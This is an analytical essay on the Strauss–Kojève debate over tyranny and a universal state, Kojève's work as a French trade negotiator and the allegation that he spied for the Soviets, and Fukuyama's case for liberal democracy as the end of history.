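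The example of Alexander is weaker than it looks. According to Plutarch, Aristotle advised him to lead the Greeks as friends and to rule other peoples as a master. If this is true, Alexander's empire became more universal because he ignored Aristotle's advice.

### Should philosophers advise rulers?

Kojève thought that philosophers should advise rulers, but he criticized the way Simonides did it. Simonides describes an ideal tyranny without explaining how Hiero could get there from the one he has. Hiero would have to decide, for example, what to do about his mercenaries while people still wanted to kill him. Working this out would leave a philosopher no time for philosophy. Kojève therefore gave the task to "intellectuals", who adapt philosophical ideas to the situation a ruler faces. The ruler's actions then change the world, which gives philosophers something new to understand.

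Kojève's examples of philosophers who advised rulers are Plato with Dionysius of Syracuse, Aristotle with Alexander, and Spinoza with the Dutch statesman Johan de Witt. These examples are not encouraging. Plato's visits to Syracuse failed, a mob murdered de Witt in 1672, and historians doubt that Spinoza ever advised him.

Kojève nevertheless claimed that modern rulers had put Simonides' proposals into practice. He named António Salazar, the dictator of Portugal, and compared the prizes Simonides recommends with the Soviet Stakhanovite campaign, which honoured record-breaking workers. Strauss allowed that Salazar might be an exception. He replied that the comparison with Stalin's campaign would hold if the prizes had come with a considerable decline in the use of the secret police and the labour camps.

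Strauss gave philosophers a smaller political role than Kojève did. He thought they had to persuade their fellow citizens that philosophy is not a threat, as Plato did in Greece and Cicero in Rome, and that they could suggest modest improvements to whatever government they lived under. They should not expect any government to make philosophy its purpose, because few people want to live as philosophers do. This advice would have kept a philosopher from making excuses for Stalin. But it would do little for people who live under a very bad government, because modest improvements would not have ended slavery in Saint-Domingue.

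### Strauss's case against the final state

Strauss's argument in the "Restatement" runs in five steps.

1. Philosophy is a search for knowledge of permanent questions, such as what justice is and how one should live. It does not need recognition. Strauss thought that we always see these questions more clearly than any answer to them, and that a thinker who becomes surer of his answer than of its difficulties has stopped being a philosopher and has become a sectarian. A mass following, Kojève's remedy for the prejudices of a small circle, would only make the sect bigger.

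2. Most people will not be satisfied by rational recognition. Even if everyone has good reason to be content in the final state, people do not always act on good reasons. Few people can become wise, and the wise do not want to rule, so the world will probably have an unwise ruler.

3. If struggle and work make people human, as Kojève holds, then a state in which nobody has to struggle or do real work is the home of Nietzsche's last man.

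4. Some people will revolt, even without a programme. Strauss accepted that their revolt would be "nihilistic" and would perhaps fail. But he thought that by then it might be "the only great and noble deed that is possible".

5. A world tyrant with modern technology could suppress such people, and thought would have nowhere to flee. In earlier times philosophers hid their real opinions from rulers or went abroad. The "Universal and Final Tyrant" would have the means to find and stop even modest attempts to think, and he would claim to be defending the true philosophy against false ones.

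The argument about the last man assumes that war or work makes people human. It is effective against Kojève, who accepted this premise. Strauss did not hold it, and suggested that perhaps thinking makes people human. If he is right, people in the final state could stay human by thinking, and comfort would give them more time for it. Strauss's own objection to the final state therefore rests on the danger to thought.

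Kojève did not think a revolt would matter, because it would only restart history, which would reach the same end again. Strauss had foreseen this reply. He asked whether a new start would not be better than an endless inhuman ending, and compared the new start to spring, which people enjoy although they know that winter will return. Frost finds it striking that Strauss calls on the kind of warlike men he had criticized in his commentary on the *Hiero*. The appeal is also hard to defend, because a revolution without aims would kill many contented people so that a few could feel noble.

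The argument about escape is the strongest part of Strauss's case, and both men's lives support it. Kojève left Soviet Russia in 1920, and Strauss was abroad when Hitler came to power in Germany and did not return to live there. Either might have died or fallen silent if the same government had ruled everywhere. Frost suggests that Strauss may have been thinking of Edward Gibbon, who described the Roman Empire as a prison for its ruler's enemies because only the ocean, deserts and hostile tribes lay beyond its frontiers. Gibbon quotes Cicero's reminder to the exiled Marcellus that he was equally within the conqueror's power wherever he was.

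But a world state that no one can leave need not be a tyranny. It could have courts, elections and strong regional governments, and Strauss gives only general reasons for thinking that an unwise ruler would abolish them. He also says little here about the wars that separate states fight with each other, though by 1950 two states had atomic bombs. In any case, Strauss (1963) told his audience in *The Crisis of Our Time* that the conflict between the West and communism had made a universal society impossible for the foreseeable future.

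Kojève had an answer to the fear of a world tyrant in a long manuscript on law that he wrote during the war and that Strauss had almost certainly never seen. As Frost explains, Kojève defines justice through a disinterested judge, one whom anyone else could replace without changing the verdict. No existing judge fits this definition, because each comes from one nation, one period and usually one governing group. In the final state there would be no foreigners, no governing group and no further change, so any citizen could be the judge. Kojève concluded that government by some people over others would disappear, leaving only administration.

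If all citizens agree about justice, it does not matter which of them judges. Kojève assumed this agreement, but Strauss denied that it could ever exist. Frost points out that Strauss thought a state could be universal but not homogeneous, because people would always differ in ability and wisdom. On this view, an attempt to build Kojève's state would produce its worldwide power but not its equality.

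### Satisfied automata

Kojève replied to Strauss's "Restatement" in a letter of 19 September 1950. He agreed that the final state would contain no human beings in the historical sense, only "automata". The healthy ones would be satisfied with sports, art and eroticism, and the sick ones would be locked up. The tyrant would become an administrator, a cog in a machine that automata had made for automata.

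In the letter, Kojève concedes most of what Strauss had said about the last man and disputes only whether the result is a reason to reject the final state. Frost writes that Strauss does not seem to have received a direct response to this criticism, but the letter comes close to one. The blog post *Okay, who's heard of Alexander Kojeve?* (2012) takes Kojève to mean that such a life would be infinitely preferable to life in 1950. His wording is less enthusiastic than that, and "automata" is an odd word to use if he meant to recommend such a life.

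Kojève concedes more in his remark about the sick. His state was supposed to be stable because its citizens were satisfied, but if the administrators lock up the people it fails to satisfy, then force keeps it stable. Calling these people sick does not solve this problem, because the administrators decide who is sick. Soviet officials later used this method on the dissident general Petro Grigorenko. Psychiatrists declared him mentally ill in 1964 and again in 1969, and he spent years in psychiatric hospitals.

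Kojève may have meant only that the final state, like every society, would confine some people who are dangerous and ill. But he was answering Strauss, who had just asked about rebels, and he mentions no other place for them there.

Kojève makes an exception for philosophers. People who are dissatisfied with purposeless activity can contemplate until they become wise, and so become "gods". This is hard to reconcile with his review, where he called Strauss's division between the few who philosophize and the many who do not a prejudice. A few gods living among automata would be a sharper division than Strauss's, and it is difficult to see how the two groups could recognize each other as equals.

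### What each side leaves unproved

In the same letter Kojève identified the central question in the argument, which is whether human nature exists. If it does, he wrote, then Strauss is right in everything, but Strauss has drawn conclusions from this premise without proving it. The criticism is correct, because Strauss assumes that some people in every age will want to think for themselves and others will want to do great deeds, whatever kind of society they grow up in. There are plenty of historical examples, but Kojève can answer that they all come from societies that had not reached the end of history.

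That answer makes Kojève's own theory untestable until the final state exists. He leaves two other premises unproved. He writes that the desire for recognition "is, I believe, the ultimate motive" of all political struggle, but offers no evidence that would persuade someone who disagrees. When Strauss objected that some people pursue philosophy for its own sake, Kojève replied that philosophers do receive admiration, so nobody can show that they do not seek it. But nobody can show that they do seek it either, just as we cannot conclude from doctors' salaries that no doctor cares about the sick.

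According to *Theoretical Life, Practical Life*, an article on the debate, Kojève held that truth exists only so far as people realize it in history, whereas Strauss refused to regard truth as something people can possess. Kojève's view of truth is the remaining premise of his argument, and he needs it to judge ideas by their historical success. Without it, an idea's victory may show only that its supporters had greater military strength. Strauss also accused Kojève of assuming what he set out to prove when he claimed that history is over.

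In a closing paragraph that appeared in the French edition but that he left out of the English one, Strauss wrote that philosophy in the classical sense presupposes an eternal order that history does not affect. He admitted that this presupposition, his own starting point, is not self-evident. Later editors restored the paragraph, which shows that Strauss knew he had not refuted Kojève's view that being itself changes in the course of history. The debate is therefore more even than English readers had long supposed.

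Much of Strauss's political argument holds even if there is no eternal order. A person can doubt that human nature is fixed and still think it reckless to create a government that nobody can leave, since its founders may be wrong about what will satisfy their descendants. Kojève needs much stronger assumptions, because he claims to know that nobody will have a good reason to leave.

### George Grant and later readers

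The Canadian philosopher George Grant (1918–1988) wrote the best-known early response. In *Tyranny and wisdom*, Grant (1964) commented on the propositions he considered fundamental for political theory rather than summarizing the debate. Grant had once admired Hegel and believed in progress. VoegelinView describes how he lost that faith and came to agree with Strauss that the universal and homogeneous state would more likely be the worst of human conditions than a goal to work for. According to ISI's foreword to *The Wisdom of Our Ancestors*, a book on conservative humanism, Grant thought such a state could only be a tyranny because it would have to resist contemplation and religious awe.

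Grant, a Christian, did not accept all of Strauss's case. Strauss admired the ancient philosophers for refusing unlimited technical progress, but Grant observed that the hungry, the sick and the tired can hardly be expected to consider such limits as calmly as a philosopher. This is a serious objection because Strauss writes mostly about the dangers to great deeds and to thought, and says little in the "Restatement" about people whom technology has kept alive.

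Grant also gave technology a larger role. Marcin Polakowski, who translated the essay into Polish as *Tyrania i mądrość*, reads him as suggesting that Kojève's state comes about as people learn to treat nature and themselves as material for technical control. A technology always serves some purpose, so it can replace thinking about purposes, and societies that use the same technologies become more alike. On this account, a homogeneous world could come about without anyone fighting for recognition. Strauss's influence on Grant is disputed. Dunn (2025) argues that the influence of the French philosopher and mystic Simone Weil explains better than Strauss's why Grant refused to treat what is historically necessary as good.

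*Philosophy, history, and tyranny* (2016), a collection edited by Timothy Burns and Bryan-Paul Frost, is the first comprehensive study of the debate, according to its abstract. Its appendix prints Kojève's unabridged response to Strauss for the first time, according to the bookseller Unifachbuch. Many writers on the debate come from among Strauss's readers, and Frost is useful because he takes Kojève's side seriously.

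In his later essay, Frost asks what is so terribly wrong with a world where nobody needs courage in battle or has to do back-breaking work. He doubts that most people would share Strauss's fears, since so many move to liberal democracies when they can. This migration is good evidence that people value prosperity and equal rights more than noble struggle. But the migrants are leaving one state for another, and Strauss expected a world state to abolish that freedom.

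## Kojève as a French trade official

Kojève was himself an administrator when he told Strauss in 1950 that the last tyrant would become one. He had joined the French economics ministry in 1945 and worked on foreign trade there until his death in June 1968.

Kojève's philosophy gave him a reason to take the job. If the French Revolution had settled the basic principle of politics, as he believed, nobody had to fight over principles any more. The principle still had to be applied by making poor regions richer and bringing the laws of different countries into line, which officials do through tariffs, prices and quotas. Kojève joined an office where Engels's "administration of things" might be taking over. According to Scholz (2024), in *The Art of Diplomacy*, he thought that a critic who never takes the government's point of view does not deserve to be taken seriously. In his last interview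 he said that he loved the work because an intellectual can only have a successful book, while an official gets things done.

### The Latin Empire

In a 1945 memorandum, *Outline of a Doctrine of French Policy*, Kojève proposed that France, Italy and Spain form a "Latin Empire" with France as the senior member, an idea that seems to point away from a world state. It is unclear whom he wrote it for. Robert Howse, in a 2004 essay for the Hoover Institution, says it was Charles de Gaulle, then head of the provisional government. Weslati names an official, Jean Filippi. A French selection from the memorandum dates it to 27 August 1945 and says the intended reader is unknown.

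Kojève argued that changes in weapons forced political units to grow. A medieval baron could defend his independence with men carrying swords and spears, but once war required artillery, which barons could not afford, kingdoms absorbed them. Nation-states could pay for machine guns and cannon, but by 1940 an army needed tanks and aircraft, which Kojève thought only a union of nations could supply. His main evidence was Germany, which had 80 million people and still had to bring in more than 10 million foreign workers. Because Hitler's state belonged to a single nation, it could only treat them as slaves. Kojève concluded that Germany lost because it wanted to win as a nation-state. He gave little weight to the fact that Germany was fighting the United States, the Soviet Union and the British Empire at once, which would have defeated most multinational empires too.

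Kojève expected Germany to rearm on the American side within a generation, to balance a Soviet Union that would be much stronger in ten or fifteen years. West Germany did join NATO in 1955. He thought that once Germany rearmed, France alone would become a satellite, but that France, Italy and Spain together could stay ahead of Germany and keep out of a third world war. Under his plan, the three countries would pool their colonies, mainly in Africa, and share a policy on foreign trade. They had related languages and a Catholic culture, which he thought gave them a talent for leisure that humanity would need once national and social conflicts were over.

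Kojève saw the regional empire as a stage towards the world state. He wrote that it is impossible "to jump from the Nation to Humanity without going via Empire". In his view, Trotsky had tried to make that jump, and Stalin had shown political genius by building a Soviet empire instead. Howse, in his Hoover Institution essay, therefore finds no contradiction between the regional empire and the world state. But Kojève does not explain how armed empires, each with its own religion and way of life, would later merge. He also wanted the Latin Empire to preserve a particular civilization, while his final state gives nationality no weight. He may have been writing for readers who cared about France, since he was looking for a government post at the time.

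Howse compares the plan to a blueprint for the European Union. The two are similar in method, because Kojève wanted neighbouring countries to build a political union on a shared economy, but their members were very different. West Germany was a founding member of the European Economic Community (EEC), the common market that six countries created in 1957, and Spain did not join until 1986.

### Inside the ministry

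Robert Marjolin, who had attended Kojève's lectures on Hegel and now ran the foreign trade department, hired him as a translator. In 1948 Kojève became a *chargé de mission*, an adviser outside the normal chain of command, and held that position for twenty years. The fullest account in English of his notes to his superiors is van Batenburg's undergraduate thesis, *Alexandre Kojève and his Quest to Actualize the 'Universal and Homogenous State'* (2023), which is based on the archives.

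His colleagues remembered him as very powerful. Bernard Clappier, who later headed the department, said he, Kojève and the diplomat Olivier Wormser had ruled over all France's international economic negotiations. Raymond Barre, later prime minister, credited Kojève with the idea of opening European markets gradually, through common lists of goods that countries would trade freely. These witnesses were friends who spoke after his death, and van Batenburg admits that nobody can verify how far the notes shaped policy. He also quotes the legal scholar Christophe Kletzer, who thinks writers have mostly exaggerated Kojève's influence on the formation of Europe, but that he really did have a say in world trade.

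Kojève's first big assignment was to help negotiate the charter of an International Trade Organization in Havana in 1948. The organization would have promoted jobs and development as well as freer trade, but its charter never came into force because the United States did not ratify it. That left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty for lowering tariffs. Kojève thought GATT served American power, but he learned its text better than anyone else in France.

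### Giving to the colonies

In his Düsseldorf lecture of 16 January 1957, Kojève praised Henry Ford and then turned to colonies. He argued that poor countries were now in the position workers had been in before Ford raised their wages. Rich countries bought their raw materials cheaply and kept the profit, so the poor countries could buy little in return. He warned his audience of industrialists and politicians that poor clients are bad clients and may become dangerous.

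He therefore proposed a "giving colonialism", in which rich countries would give poor ones more than they took. The rich countries would agree to keep the prices of raw materials high and stable, and the law would require them to invest their profits locally or give aid. Each group of rich countries would look after a region, and Europe's would be the lands around the Mediterranean.

The comparison with Ford is imperfect. A car maker who raises wages keeps his best workers, but a country that pays more for cocoa cannot make the growers buy its goods, so its rivals may get the customers without sharing the cost. Compulsory payments would solve this only if all the rich countries agreed to bind themselves. Industrial workers could also press for higher wages through unions and, in time, votes, which colonies lacked.

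Kojève told his audience that France already invested five or six times as much in its colonies and former colonies as it drew from them. Nine days earlier, the French government had given General Jacques Massu's paratroopers police powers in Algiers, where Algerians were fighting for independence. Kojève had made the struggle for recognition central to his reading of Hegel, so he should have known that people who risk their lives for it will not settle for better export prices.

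His advice on Africa shows the same blind spot. In January 1961 he proposed that the newly independent states associated with the EEC form a single organization, which could present demands only if all its members agreed. European experts would help to staff it. He advised the EEC to help the Africans set it up, "or even to impose this organization upon them", which left little room for equal recognition.

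### The Kennedy Round

Kojève's best-documented negotiation is the Kennedy Round, the GATT talks held in Geneva from 1964 to 1967. In 1962 President Kennedy won the power to cut American tariffs by half, and the United States proposed that everyone make the same cut across the board.

Kojève objected that cutting all tariffs by the same percentage would preserve the inequality between them. In Scholz's example, the United States charges 40 per cent on a product and the EEC charges 10. If both halve their tariffs, the rates become 20 and 5. The gap halves, but the American rate is still four times the European one, and 20 per cent may keep a product out when 5 per cent does not. Kojève wanted the highest tariffs to fall most, a method called *écrêtement*, or lopping off the peaks. Under such a rule, the American rate might fall to 15 and the European one to 8.

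German delegates had worked out the idea in the late 1950s, and Kojève made it public. In May 1963 he planted an article in the *New York Herald Tribune* that presented the idea as the French reply to Washington, although his government had not approved it. When a Canadian delegate asked him whether this was French policy, Kojève replied, "No, but it will be."

The Americans refused to consider the method, and the French side quietly dropped it. But after the article, the American negotiators could no longer deny that some of their tariffs were far higher than Europe's. Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister, was so angry at French obstruction that he reportedly threatened to leave the Common Market. Kojève also spread a rumour that Eric Wyndham White, the head of the GATT, was exhausted and about to retire, which alarmed the British and upset Wyndham White.

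The round ended with an average cut of 35 per cent in industrial tariffs, the largest since the GATT began but less than the Americans had proposed. The negotiators did not adopt Kojève's formula, but they did hear his side's complaint, and the EEC negotiated as a single party for the first time. Scholz gives Kojève the leading role but adds that the other five member states were pursuing their own economic interests, so the result might have been much the same without him.

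### Prices and preferences

His most ambitious proposals concerned poor countries. In 1962 the United Nations decided, over French opposition, to hold a Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). Kojève came to think that France should shape the new body rather than resist it. A 1963 CIA bulletin reported talk that he wanted to dissolve the GATT and divide its work between the United Nations and the OECD, the organization of rich economies.

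In November 1963 he drafted most of what became the French position. Under it, governments would fix a fair price for each main commodity, above the market price, and rich countries would limit their own harvests and give any surplus to poor ones. In a 1962 note he had suggested that importing countries tax the difference between the two prices and give the money to the producing countries to invest. If coffee sold for 60 and the fair price was 100, the tax would be 40.

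Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the finance minister, presented the French plan when the conference opened in Geneva in March 1964. Raúl Prebisch, the Argentine economist who ran the conference, had praised the French memorandum. But Britain and the United States wanted freer markets, and the developing countries wanted both higher prices and open markets. The French proposals had little effect on the negotiations and did not enter the final text. Van Batenburg cites Alfred Friedeberg, a historian of the conference, who objected that fixed prices would no longer show where goods were scarce and would distribute aid arbitrarily. The second objection is serious, because a high coffee price helps countries in proportion to the coffee they sell and does nothing for a poor country that grows none.

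Tariff preferences, which are lower tariffs on goods from poor countries, proved more lasting. They are an exception to the GATT rule that each member must offer all the others its best terms. Van Batenburg, following Kojève's biographer Dominique Auffret, says that Kojève was instrumental in winning preferences for developing countries' farm exports during the Kennedy Round. Kojève was less enthusiastic in his own notes, writing in January 1963 that freeing trade within a region does far more for integration than customs preferences do. He also worried about new industries that competed through low wages. In 1959 the French delegation to the GATT had proposed taxing such industries' goods and paying the proceeds into a development fund.

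Early in 1968 Kojève represented France at the second UNCTAD, in New Delhi, where governments agreed in principle on general tariff preferences for developing countries. What he did there is unknown. On 4 June he died of a heart attack while speaking to Common Market representatives in Brussels. The EEC introduced its general preferences in 1971.

### Did administration replace politics?

Van Batenburg argues that all this work was one project, an attempt to build the universal and homogeneous state through trade agreements. Kojève's notes give this some support, since he wrote that his political goal was to gradually remove differences in income per head between countries. But van Batenburg concedes that the proposals differed little from those of Prebisch, who reached them without Hegel. The proposals also suited France. It already paid its former colonies more than the world price for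 some crops, and a worldwide scheme would have made other rich countries share the cost. In 1959 Kojève recommended a regional organization for Latin America partly because its members would then join the GATT and end its "Anglo-Saxon majority". His philosophy therefore explains his advice much less well than it explains why he wanted the job.

In his letters to Carl Schmitt, Kojève wrote that foreign policy now had only one goal, to rid the world of politics. Schmitt had defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy, and in that sense Kojève was partly right about western Europe. France and Germany had fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, but when a German minister threatened to leave a customs union in the 1960s, nobody expected another war. Trade rules helped keep this peace, but so did both countries' dependence on American protection against the Soviet Union.

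If politics means arguing over who gets what and who decides, trade rules moved it to Geneva and Brussels. The planted article, the rumour about Wyndham White and the plan to change the majority in the GATT were all politics in this sense. Interest groups at home also took part, as when American textile lobbyists told their government that cheap imports endangered national security because the country might become unable to clothe its soldiers.

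Moving politics to such places also made it harder for voters to follow. They can remove a minister, but few French voters could have named the adviser who drafted their country's position on world food prices. In 1945 Kojève had rejected the liberal hope that a mere administration could replace the state. He had also written that relations between nations inside an empire would give democracy new problems, but he did little to solve them as an official.

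### The letter to Stalin and the spying allegation

Before he worked for France, Kojève tried to advise other governments. In November 1940, when German troops held Paris and Stalin was still at peace with Hitler, he began a letter to Stalin. According to Weslati, Kojève had finished several versions by early March 1941 and took one to the Soviet vice-consul, who promised to send it in the next diplomatic bag. The photographer Eugene Rubin, who shared his flat, recalled that Kojève spoke of a few notes, some predictions and some advice.

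The surviving text is much longer, a Russian manuscript of more than 900 pages that Kojève left with Bataille. Weslati uses its outlines to reconstruct the letter as an introduction to philosophy that would justify Stalin's actions, as Hegel had justified Napoleon's. She infers that Kojève expected an invitation to Moscow. But nobody has shown that the letter arrived, and the version he delivered is lost.

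The letter is not evidence of spying, because Kojève seems to have been ready to advise almost anyone in power. In May 1942 he finished a study of authority with recommendations for Marshal Pétain's Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany, and he received a cordial reply. He also worked for the Resistance, distributing leaflets and using his knowledge of languages to get behind enemy lines.

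The spying allegation became widely known in 1999, when *Le Monde* reported that Kojève might have been an informer for Soviet intelligence from 1938 to 1968. The newspaper drew on French counter-intelligence and on Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who had defected. According to *Kojève out of Eurasia*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, Kojève often called himself Stalin's *conscience*, and his colleagues had taken this for a joke. After 1999 people began to take it more seriously. The French word can also mean "consciousness", which is how Weslati translates it. In that sense he was claiming to be Stalin's Hegel, not admitting to spying.

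Some writers now state the allegation as fact. Patchen (2003), in *Alexandre Kojeve*, calls him a "mole", relying on a three-page French counter-intelligence dossier that *Le Monde* had cited. The summary of Legros's article *Alexandre Kojève. L'agent trouble de la raison* (2025) says he worked for the KGB while serving the French state. According to the blog post *Philosopher, backchannel man, spy* (2018), Raymond Nart, a former French counter-intelligence officer, wrote about Kojève in the journal *Commentaire* in 2018.

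A short dossier records what an intelligence service believed or what a source had told it, which may be correct. Proof would require something like a Soviet record of what Kojève handed over and to whom, and no such record is publicly known. Weslati, writing before Nart's article, called the reports speculation.

His policies don't settle the matter either. Moscow had been asking for a world trade conference since 1955 and would have welcomed the end of the GATT, but so would French officials who resented American power. His scorn for the Soviet economy in 1957 doesn't clear him, because an agent would want a cover. The letter of 1941 doesn't fit the allegation well, since a man who had been informing for three years should have had a better way to reach Moscow than through a vice-consul. But Soviet consulates often housed intelligence officers. The sociologist Raymond Aron, who had attended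 the lectures, heard Kojève call himself a strict Stalinist before the war but believed that he later served France with complete loyalty. Aron was a friend, however, and he died in 1983, sixteen years before the allegation appeared in *Le Monde*.

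## Fukuyama's argument for liberal democracy as the final form of government

Two decades after Kojève's death, Fukuyama used Kojève's reading of Hegel to interpret the decline of communism. Fukuyama had studied under Allan Bloom, a pupil of Strauss who edited the English edition of Kojève's lectures. Bloom invited him to speak at the University of Chicago in a series titled "The Decline of the West". According to *Francis Fukuyama's Failures of Imagination*, a hostile review of his memoir in The New Republic, Fukuyama accepted on condition that he could take a more optimistic view. He gave the lecture in February 1989, and *The National Interest*, a foreign policy magazine, published it that summer as "The End of History?"

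### The 1989 essay

Fukuyama argued that liberalism had no "viable systematic alternatives" left. He called a state liberal if its laws protect everyone's freedom, and democratic if it exists only with its people's consent. He thought liberalism had won in people's ideas but expected practice to lag behind. History could end, in his view, without every country becoming a successful liberal society, as long as the others stopped claiming to represent a higher form of society. He thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to become liberal or democratic soon, but he still treated Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms as a turning point because they let Soviet citizens say openly that their system was no better than the West's.

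Fukuyama defended this emphasis on ideas with an example from the German sociologist Max Weber. Employers who raised the piece rate expected peasants to work more, but a man used to earning two and a half marks a day worked less, because he could now earn the same amount in fewer hours and preferred the time off. Fukuyama concluded that economic incentives depend on what people value. He applied the same reasoning to China and the Soviet Union, where the defects of central planning had been visible for thirty or forty years but leaders turned away from it only when their beliefs changed. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet economy was growing fast in the 1950s and had slowed badly by the 1980s, which gave Gorbachev a material reason for doubt that Khrushchev did not have.

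Fascism was the first of liberalism's two great rivals to fall. Fascists thought that liberal societies were weak and materialistic, and that a strong state could create a united people. Fukuyama thought fascism lost its appeal because it promised endless conflict and had ended in the ruins of Berlin and Hiroshima, not because people found it morally repulsive. That is a reasonable argument against nationalists who try to conquer their neighbours, but a weaker one against dictatorships that stay within their borders. Fukuyama's definition of fascism excluded most of these dictatorships. He counted imperial Japan as fascist, but not Pinochet's Chile.

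Communists raised the more serious objection, that capital and labour must always be in conflict. Fukuyama answered, with Kojève, that modern America had essentially achieved Marx's classless society. He admitted that the gap between rich and poor Americans had grown, but blamed the culture and history of particular groups, above all the legacy of slavery, rather than the country's laws. A legacy of slavery can help explain why black Americans were poorer than white Americans, but not why American incomes grew more equal for decades and then, from the 1970s, less equal again.

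Fukuyama then asked whether religion or nationalism might succeed where fascism and communism had failed. He conceded an "emptiness at the core of liberalism", but doubted that politics could fill it. In his account, liberalism arose because states built on religion could not keep the peace once their people disagreed about how to live. In 1989 only Islam offered a religious state as an alternative, and he thought this had little appeal to non-Muslims.

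Fukuyama argued that most nationalists want independence from another people and have no programme for running an economy or a government, so a nationalist can also be a liberal. He attributed much ethnic conflict to governments that their people had not chosen. The Baltic states soon fitted this account when they left the Soviet Union and became democracies. Sri Lanka, whose Tamils Fukuyama listed among the peoples with unresolved grievances, does not fit it. The country had held competitive elections since independence, and the Sinhalese majority had used its votes to make Sinhala the only official language in 1956.

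Fukuyama expected the world to divide into a "post-historical" part, where states compete over trade, and a part still in history, where they go on fighting. Terrorism and wars of national liberation would continue. He thought Russian nationalists believed in their cause more passionately than the remaining communists did, and that fascism might still have a future in Russia. He was less wary of China, which he compared to de Gaulle's France.

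The essay ends gloomily. In the lecture text, Fukuyama calls the end of history "a very sad event". Quillette's review *Last Man Standing* quotes the better-known magazine wording, "a very sad time". He predicted that economic calculation and consumer demand would replace courage and idealism, and that there would be no more art or philosophy, only the upkeep of the museum of human history. This was bleaker than Kojève's first account, in which art survived. Fukuyama admitted to nostalgia for history and wrote that he could never settle down in the Common Market bureaucracy as Kojève had. He added that centuries of boredom might get history started again.

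### The Mechanism

In the essay Fukuyama had warned against explaining politics by economics, but three years later he began *The End of History and the Last Man* with an economic explanation. McCarney finds large tensions in the book and identifies two "devices," as he calls them, that are supposed to drive history: modern natural science and the desire for recognition. Fukuyama makes a separate argument from each, the first leading to capitalism and the second to democracy.

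Fukuyama calls his argument from science the Mechanism. Science is the only large human activity that people generally agree is cumulative, since each generation starts from what earlier ones discovered. It therefore moves in one direction, and he argues that it moves societies in one direction too, through war and economic growth.

A state that wants to stay independent cannot ignore its neighbours' better weapons. To acquire such weapons it needs taxes, schools and engineers, and a central government strong enough to organize them. Fukuyama calls this "defensive modernization". After Napoleon's army landed in Egypt in 1798, the country's governor, Muhammad Ali, built a European-trained army so effective that it threatened his own overlord, the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II. The sultan responded by massacring the Janissaries, an old military corps, and opening secular schools. Commodore Perry's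 naval guns had a similar effect in Japan, where within a few decades the government introduced compulsory schooling and replaced the samurai with a conscript army of peasants. Fukuyama gives revolutionary Iran as an exception, because its oil sales allowed it to have Western fighter aircraft while rejecting Western thinking.

Growth has the same effect in peacetime. Modern industry needs workers who can move to where the jobs are and who can read, so people leave their villages and their children go to school. Firms that hire by ability usually do better than firms that hire by kinship, and the authority of clans and landlords declines. According to Fukuyama, apartheid broke down partly because South African industry needed black workers in the cities, while the system required them to live in the countryside.

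Fukuyama thought that central planning could bring a country to the level of European industry in the 1950s, but not to an economy based on information and invention. He imagined an intellectually honest guerrilla leader in Peru planning a communist revolution. The leader would have to expect a generation of hardship to bring the country to the level of East Germany in the 1960s or 1970s. The country would then stay there until another revolution restored capitalism, so it would be easier to start with capitalism. The Soviet failure to overtake America supports this argument.

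The Mechanism would reverse if people could unlearn science, and Fukuyama considers two ways this might happen. A society could give up science on purpose, but it would be vulnerable to societies that kept it. A nuclear war might destroy most of the world's technology, but if the survivors remembered the scientific method, they would eventually rebuild both the technology and much of modern society. The argument about giving up science depends on the threat of war, though, which Fukuyama expects to fade among liberal democracies. In a fully peaceful world, a country could choose to be poorer and less technical without being conquered.

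### Where the Mechanism stops

Fukuyama admits that science brings societies only to "the gates of the Promised Land of liberal democracy". Japan after 1868 and Bismarck's Germany industrialized under authoritarian governments, and Singapore grew rich under one. He accepts that authoritarian states can grow faster than democracies. The United States established a stable democracy while most of its people were farmers.

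Rich countries are nevertheless much more likely to be democratic than poor ones, as the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset showed in 1959. Fukuyama considers several explanations and finds each flawed. The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that a complex economy creates so many groups with competing interests that only a democracy can settle their disputes in a way they all accept. Pollution is Fukuyama's best example. People in communist Poland could not protest effectively against dirty factories, and infant mortality in Kraków was four times the national average. Another explanation is that dictatorships decay because they have no accepted way to replace a bad leader. Both arguments show that dictatorships often govern badly, but they don't explain why people who are growing richer under a competent dictatorship should want to vote.

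### Spain's two steps to democracy

Spain shows what each of Fukuyama's arguments can explain. When Francisco Franco won the civil war in 1939, Spain was mainly agricultural, and landowners had raised supporters for him among the peasants who depended on them. His government opened the economy to foreign trade in the late 1950s, and in the decade before he died in 1975 the economy grew by 7.1 per cent a year. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of Spaniards working in agriculture fell from half to 21 per cent, and the share living in cities of more than 100,000 people rose from 18 to 34 per cent. Peasants who had moved to Barcelona or Madrid no longer depended on a landlord. Fukuyama writes that a new Franco would not have found the supporters to recruit an army.

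Laureano López Rodó, who managed Franco's development plan, reportedly said that Spain would be ready for democracy when income per head reached 2,000 dollars. It was 2,446 dollars in 1974. Franco's government had delivered prosperity, so Spaniards had economic reasons to be satisfied with it. Fukuyama argues that they wanted democracy anyway because education and a decent income make people more aware of their own worth. They come to resent a government that treats them like children, and only one that answers to them as equals can satisfy them.

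After Franco's death, strikes spread, King Juan Carlos appointed a reforming prime minister, and about 94 per cent of voters in a 1976 referendum approved the change to an elected parliament. The desire for recognition is part of the explanation, but Spaniards had other motives too. Strikers wanted higher wages during rapid inflation, and business leaders wanted to join the European Economic Community, which would not admit a dictatorship. Many people also wanted recognition as Catalans or Basques, and in September 1977 perhaps a million marched in Barcelona for Catalan self-government. Fukuyama considers this recognition of a particular nation less rational than the equal recognition of citizens.

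Spain had also been a democratic republic from 1931, when it was much poorer, so its people did not need industrialization to want a vote. That republic ended in civil war, but the democracy established in the 1970s has lasted. This suggests that industrialization did more to make democracy stable than to make Spaniards want it.

South Korea is better evidence for the argument from recognition. In 1987 its economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year, yet huge crowds came out to demand direct presidential elections after police tortured a student to death. Fukuyama had already noted in his essay that educated Koreans found military rule intolerable when Japan, which was only a little more developed economically, had had a parliament for more than forty years.

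### Wanting to be equal and wanting to be superior

Fukuyama uses *thymos* to explain why people want democracy and why they may tire of it. He divides it into *isothymia*, the desire to be recognized as equal to others, and *megalothymia*, the desire to be recognized as superior. Equal rights satisfy *isothymia*, but they give an ambitious person only the same recognition as everyone else. In his memoir, as Quillette reports, he writes that *megalothymia* is necessary for any kind of human excellence and also drives "narcissists and tyrants". A liberal society therefore has to let people excel without letting them rule over others.

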